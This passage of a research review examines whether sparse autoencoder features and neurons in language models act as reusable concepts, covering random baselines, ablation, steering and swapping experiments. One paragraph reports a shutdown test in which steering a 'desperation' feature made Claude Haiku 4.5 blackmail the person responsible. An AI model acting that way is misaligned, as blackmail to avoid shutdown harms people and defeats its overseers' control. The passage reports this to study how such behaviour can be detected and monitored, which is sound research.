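Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coming within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of a given concept. But it can get closer than the word "frozen" suggests. A direction at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every concept direction is nearly at right angles to *r*, so training can choose *u* to point at the concept. The result has a similarity of about 0.6 to the concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

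A tighter minimum similarity of 0.95 lets directions turn by at most 18 degrees. Compared with keeping random directions fixed, allowing this small movement raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, but it did not improve probing.

Interpretation and probing scores depend on when a feature fires. In both decoder baselines, the encoder is free to learn when features fire, so their good scores don't show that interpretable firing can arise without learning. The frozen encoder is a better null test for that, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretation score above 0.7, and on single-feature probing it beat guessing by 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE.

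Even so, 0.14 is high for random firing patterns. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. A rough calculation supports this. The best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.09 to any given concept direction. If texts with and without the concept are 10 standard deviations apart along the concept direction, and the variation is the same in every direction, they are about 0.9 standard deviations apart along the best random direction. That is enough to classify about 67% of texts correctly. A random feature can carry some information about a real concept because the language model has learned to represent that concept strongly.

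Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each measure separately. The results also don't show that trained features are instance-bound, because none of the four measures tests whether a feature keeps firing when the wording, language or domain changes. A direct test would be to reword the texts that activate frozen-encoder and trained features and compare how many features of each kind keep firing.

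### Where random directions fail

On some measures, learned features score far higher than random ones. Olson and colleagues measured how completely DINOv2 features match broad categories. For each feature, they took the ImageNet classes on which it fires and found the smallest category in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, that contains them all. Coverage is the share of that category's classes on which the feature fires. For example, a feature that fires on six of eight kinds of whale has a coverage of 0.75.

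| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

About one SAE feature in 1,000 passed the stricter threshold, 80 times the rate for random vectors. None of the original units passed, but this is weak evidence because fewer than one would be expected to pass at the random vectors' rate. A feature that fires on only one class automatically has a coverage of 1, so many of the 479 features may detect just one class. Even so, the 90 whole-group features from one late layer are enough to put SAE features well ahead of random vectors.

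Some of the advantage may come from sparsity. A unit that responds to most images will fire on many unrelated classes and have low coverage, whatever else it represents. An SAE with a frozen encoder and the same L0 would be a fairer comparison. The difference was also less clear when Korznikov and colleagues inspected features of trained and random SAEs for the image model CLIP. Some trained features in two layers showed clearer concepts, but many in two other layers were ambiguous.

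Yang and colleagues did match sparsity. Besides translating terms, they used SAE features to find the same mathematical problem in different formal languages, after removing names and comments. Their random dictionary had the same number of features and the same L0 as the SAE, and they used the same weighting and scoring as for the translated terms.

| From Lean 4 to | Learned features | Random dictionary |
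|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.961 | 0.865 |
| HOL Light | 0.898 | 0.349 |
| Metamath | 0.661 | 0.146 |

Isabelle looks much like Lean, so even random directions pick up enough shared text to find most matches. HOL Light and Metamath look very different from Lean, and on these the learned features do much better than random directions. Both dictionaries use the same activation vectors, so any exposure the language model had to these public problems during training can't explain the gap. The learned features must therefore respond to something that stays the same when a problem is written in different notations. As with the translated sentences, this could be partly a shared topic, in this case an area of mathematics.

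## Interventions on features

A feature can fire on exactly the right words and still have no effect on what the model writes. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found that in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, more features fire on plural nouns than affect whether the model goes on to write "are" or "is". A feature without such an effect could pass every test based only on firing. But a reusable concept should also have the same effect wherever it fires, and testing this requires changing the feature while the model is running.

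### Ablation, steering and swapping

Ablation removes a feature. The researcher runs the model on a prompt where feature *i* fires, uses the SAE's encoder to find its strength, subtracts its contribution from the activation vector, and lets the remaining layers run on the result:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Any change in the output when a feature is ablated, such as a lower probability of "are", is the feature's effect on that prompt. Ablation has no effect where the feature is inactive, so it can only test contexts in which the feature is active.

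Steering adds the feature's direction, usually at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$ and can steer in any context, including ones where the feature is normally inactive. A variant called clamping sets the feature to a fixed strength $c$ by adding $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$. If a feature has strength 3 on one token and 0 on the next, steering with $\alpha = 10$ raises it to 13 and 10, while clamping at 10 gives 10 on both.

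Swapping tests whether a group of features controls one attribute and leaves others alone. RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, works this way, and the causal editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues come from the same kind of test. To test a group *S* of features that supposedly represents a city's country, the researcher runs the model on a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo, and gives the Paris vector Tokyo's strengths for those features:

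$$x' = x_{\text{Paris}} + \sum_{i \in S}\bigl(f_i(x_{\text{Tokyo}}) - f_i(x_{\text{Paris}})\bigr)\,d_i$$

If the group does represent the country, only the model's answers about which country Paris is in should change.

An ablation that doesn't change the output is hard to interpret because other features may have the same effect. Suppose two features each add 3 to a score, and the model writes "are" whenever the score is above 2. Removing either feature leaves a score of 3, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Removing both lowers the score to 0, which changes the verb.

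Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing groups of plural features from a plural subject made Pythia write singular verbs, and that the reverse intervention made it write plural ones. Singular features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. If so, the model could handle the concept "singular" correctly without a strong feature for it. Results were similar in two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

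Some of these features had narrower roles than "plural". One seemed to respond only to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another affected the verb only when other words came between it and the subject, as in "the men in the park". A researcher who tested that feature only on sentences like "The children play" would conclude that it did nothing.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues (2024) clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation. When asked about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of the model steered with this feature.

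This shows that strengthening one direction is enough to bring one topic into many kinds of answer. The feature also fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages, so there is unusually good evidence that it is reused across both inputs and outputs.

However, ordinary text never drives the feature to ten times its maximum. At that strength the added vector may overwhelm the rest of the context, so the uniform results could reflect the size of the intervention more than the feature's normal role. Showing that the model relies on this feature when it answers an ordinary question about the bridge would require an ablation. A single, hand-picked case also provides little evidence about how many other features would work or whether a simpler way of finding a "bridge" direction would do as well.

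### Steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAE features with simpler methods on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote texts with and without the concept. The researchers used these texts to train the other methods and to test how well each method detects the concept.

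In the steering test, the model received ordinary instructions, and another language model separately rated from 0 to 2 whether each response contained the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent response about the concept scores 0 if it ignores the instruction. For each concept, the best of 14 steering strengths was chosen on five instructions and tested on five others.

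| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, a very simple method that also produced Qwen's refusal direction, steered somewhat better than the labelled SAE feature. It won on 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half. Both were far less effective than asking the model for the concept.

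Choosing the SAE feature by its performance on the training texts instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Poor labels therefore explain much of the weak detection. The gap between detecting a concept and producing it is not specific to SAEs. It was wider for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than either SAE feature.

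The detection scores are not strong evidence that the features are concepts either. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, even though the test included passages that use a concept-related word in a different sense.

AxBench measures how useful a feature is for steering, which isn't quite the same as reuse. A feature that shifted every response slightly in the same direction would score badly despite its consistent effect. Comparing concept ratings across instructions at a fixed steering strength would measure consistency more directly. Wu and colleagues also chose SAE features only by label or by detection, so their results don't show whether the same dictionaries contain features that steer better.

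### Features that detect and features that drive

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported preliminary work on how to find those features. They asked a model for the color of grass and looked at two features that fired on the same token of the prompt. The strongest examples of both features were about the color green, often in computer code, and both directions promoted words for green. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing feature A changed nothing. (The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what later layers will add instead of rebuilding the vector it reads.)

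To find out why, the researchers looked at the later features that each one influences. Feature A mostly influenced features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, such as 6dbe5b, while feature B influenced features for naming colors, including one that makes the model produce the word "green". They then asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, suppressing feature A changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

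So feature A drives the output, but only for one way of expressing the color. A description based on its activating texts would be too broad, and ablating it only on the grass question would wrongly suggest that it has no effect.

The researchers tried the method on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 from activating texts alone, 0.381 with the features' connections added, and 0.355 with the words each feature directly promotes added as well. Activating texts alone were barely better than chance at predicting which feature mattered, although the researchers had picked features that looked alike.

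The distinction can matter for safety. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. It usually recognises that this is a test and refuses. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one of them made the model blackmail when strengthened. The features' connections suggested that this one was involved in acting on desperation and the others in discussing it. Someone monitoring the model for desperate behaviour would want the first kind of feature, but a label such as "desperation" doesn't distinguish between the two.

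### One style in nine languages

A feature that fires in several languages should also have the same effect in all of them. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) tested this for informal language in Gemma 2 9B. They collected 8,621 uses of words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick", in English, Hebrew and Russian. Because the same words appear in both senses, a feature that detects only a particular word can't separate the slang uses from the literal ones.

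For each feature, they subtracted how often it fired on literal uses from how often it fired on slang uses. They listed the 100 features with the largest difference in each of the three languages and kept those on all three lists. At layer 20, this left 10 of the SAE's 131,072 features. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7.

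Most slang features are therefore specific to one or two languages. A few are shared, but even these miss many cases. The shared feature with the largest average difference fired on 60% of slang uses in English (and 8% of literal ones), but on only 24% of slang uses in Hebrew and 29% in Russian.

Kialy and colleagues then averaged the directions of the 10 shared features and added the result to the activation vector at every generated token, with strengths from −150 to 100. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in the three original languages and in German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. GPT-4o-mini rated the completions from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). Formality fell as steering strength increased in all nine languages, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51. In the six new languages, average formality fell from 0.548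 at the lowest strength to 0.245 at the highest.

A comparison with random features suggests that this isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. The comparison used intervention strengths up to 150, slightly above the point where the text stops being fluent.

| Average formality | Strength −150 | Strength 150 |
|---|---|---|
| English, shared features | 0.615 | 0.165 |
| English, random features | 0.434 | 0.435 |
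| German, shared features | 0.660 | 0.205 |
| German, random features | 0.470 | 0.439 |

The completions also contained slang specific to each language. The Russian completion called the film a "bomba", an informal way to praise it. This is good evidence that the model represents something about informal style and can express it in languages the researchers did not use to find that representation.

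However, this result is for a group of ten features, whose directions have an average cosine similarity of only 0.152 to each other. If all ten directions have length 1, their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.49 to a typical member, so steering with any one of them could have a different effect. Steering with each feature separately would show whether all ten are reusable or a few account for the change.

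It is also unclear whether the shared property is informality. Slang such as "fire" and "sick" often expresses enthusiasm, and many of the sentence openings invite an opinion. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't fully separate style from meaning and emotion. Steering the model while it writes a complaint or a set of directions would help distinguish informality from enthusiasm, since those texts can be informal without being enthusiastic.

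GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings in English (0.77) and German (0.80), but less well in Hebrew (0.47) and Russian (0.37), and nobody checked them in the other five languages. About 10% of completions switched to another language, mostly English, and switches were more common when steering towards informality. Rating only the completions that stayed in the right language would show how much the switches affected the ratings.

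### Judging neurons by what they add

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026, several groups argued that this impression comes from looking mainly at neurons' inputs.

Each neuron in a language model's feed-forward (MLP) layers multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the vector that passes from layer to layer. An SAE's decoder similarly multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's strength. Researchers can therefore study what activates a neuron or feature separately from what it contributes.

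*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, addresses the second question. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John), and it adds "John" in both cases. The prompts have nothing else obvious in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

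Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read what a neuron adds using the J-lens, a technique for translating a vector inside the model into words. The J-lens relies on averages over many positions in text, and Anthropic notes that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The readings therefore describe a neuron's typical contribution, which may differ from its effect on a particular prompt.

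The "John" neuron looks tied to unrelated instances if we examine its inputs, but reusable if we examine its output. The same could be true of an SAE feature. If its activating texts seem to have nothing in common, a reader would probably judge it a poor feature, even though the same next word might fit all of them. The two "green" features are the reverse case, because their inputs look alike but their effects differ.

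But the password tool and the Gospel author share only the name "John". The neuron may be reusable in the same way as a detector for the word "watermelon", except that it helps produce a word instead of recognising one. One test would be to ask for the Gospel's author in Spanish and check whether the neuron also helps the model write "Juan".

### Whether neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. According to Cammarata, apparently unrelated jobs are mostly offshoots of one another. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata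 says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

In the essay, Cammarata also disputes the early evidence for superposition from Inception v1, the image model with the neuron for both cat faces and car fronts, arguing that most of its confusing neurons were confusing because of the model's design and weak interpretability tools. In a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

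A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. In a stricter test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron.

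*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is several thousand per layer in the largest model. SAEs typically describe a layer with tens or hundreds of active features, although the two approaches don't preserve the model's predictions equally well. Even if each neuron were easy to describe, a full description of the neurons used on one token could be far too long to read.

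Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, keep the older view that a neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides could be partly right, with superposition occurring in the vector that passes between layers, where a model has much more to store than there are dimensions, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Many SAEs work on that vector, so they could still be needed there even if neurons are readable.

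Neurons have a clear advantage for the question of reuse because they are part of the model and don't change with an SAE's random seed or training text. They also seem practical. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, though neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

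### Strong pushes and different routes

One problem with interventions is that a strong enough push can take a model into states that no ordinary text produces. In AxBench, stronger steering always made the model follow instructions less well. In the study of informal language, the generated text became much less predictable at strengths above 100, a sign that it was losing coherence.

In an extreme example, the *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" The added vector was usually 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical activation vector. In about 4% of replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, and pushing one neuron made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." This doesn't show that the neuron normally has anything to do with smallpox, even though the reply is fluent and specific.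 The *Neuron Persona Library* tried only one prompt, and it reports that about a third of replies under strong pushes change when the model processes the prompts in different batches.

Turner and colleagues describe one way steering could mislead even at moderate strength. Features share a limited number of dimensions, so strong connections can exist between features that never fire together on real text. Steering can use these connections if it activates a feature in a context where it would normally be inactive. Swapping feature strengths between real inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the resulting combination may still be new to the model.

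The same change in output can also have different causes. If Pythia uses singular verbs by default, removing a "plural" feature would produce a singular verb, but so might any damage that erased information about number. Trying to change singular verbs to plural ones is a useful check, because damage alone would be unlikely to do that. Ablating a unit may also have no visible effect even if the model uses it, because a model can produce the same output in several ways. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

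For a stricter test of reuse, a researcher could therefore remove a feature that is active at its normal strength in two unrelated contexts, such as travel writing and an engineering report, and record which features change between it and the output. If the "bridges" feature has the same function in both contexts, many of the same later features should change, even where the final wording differs.
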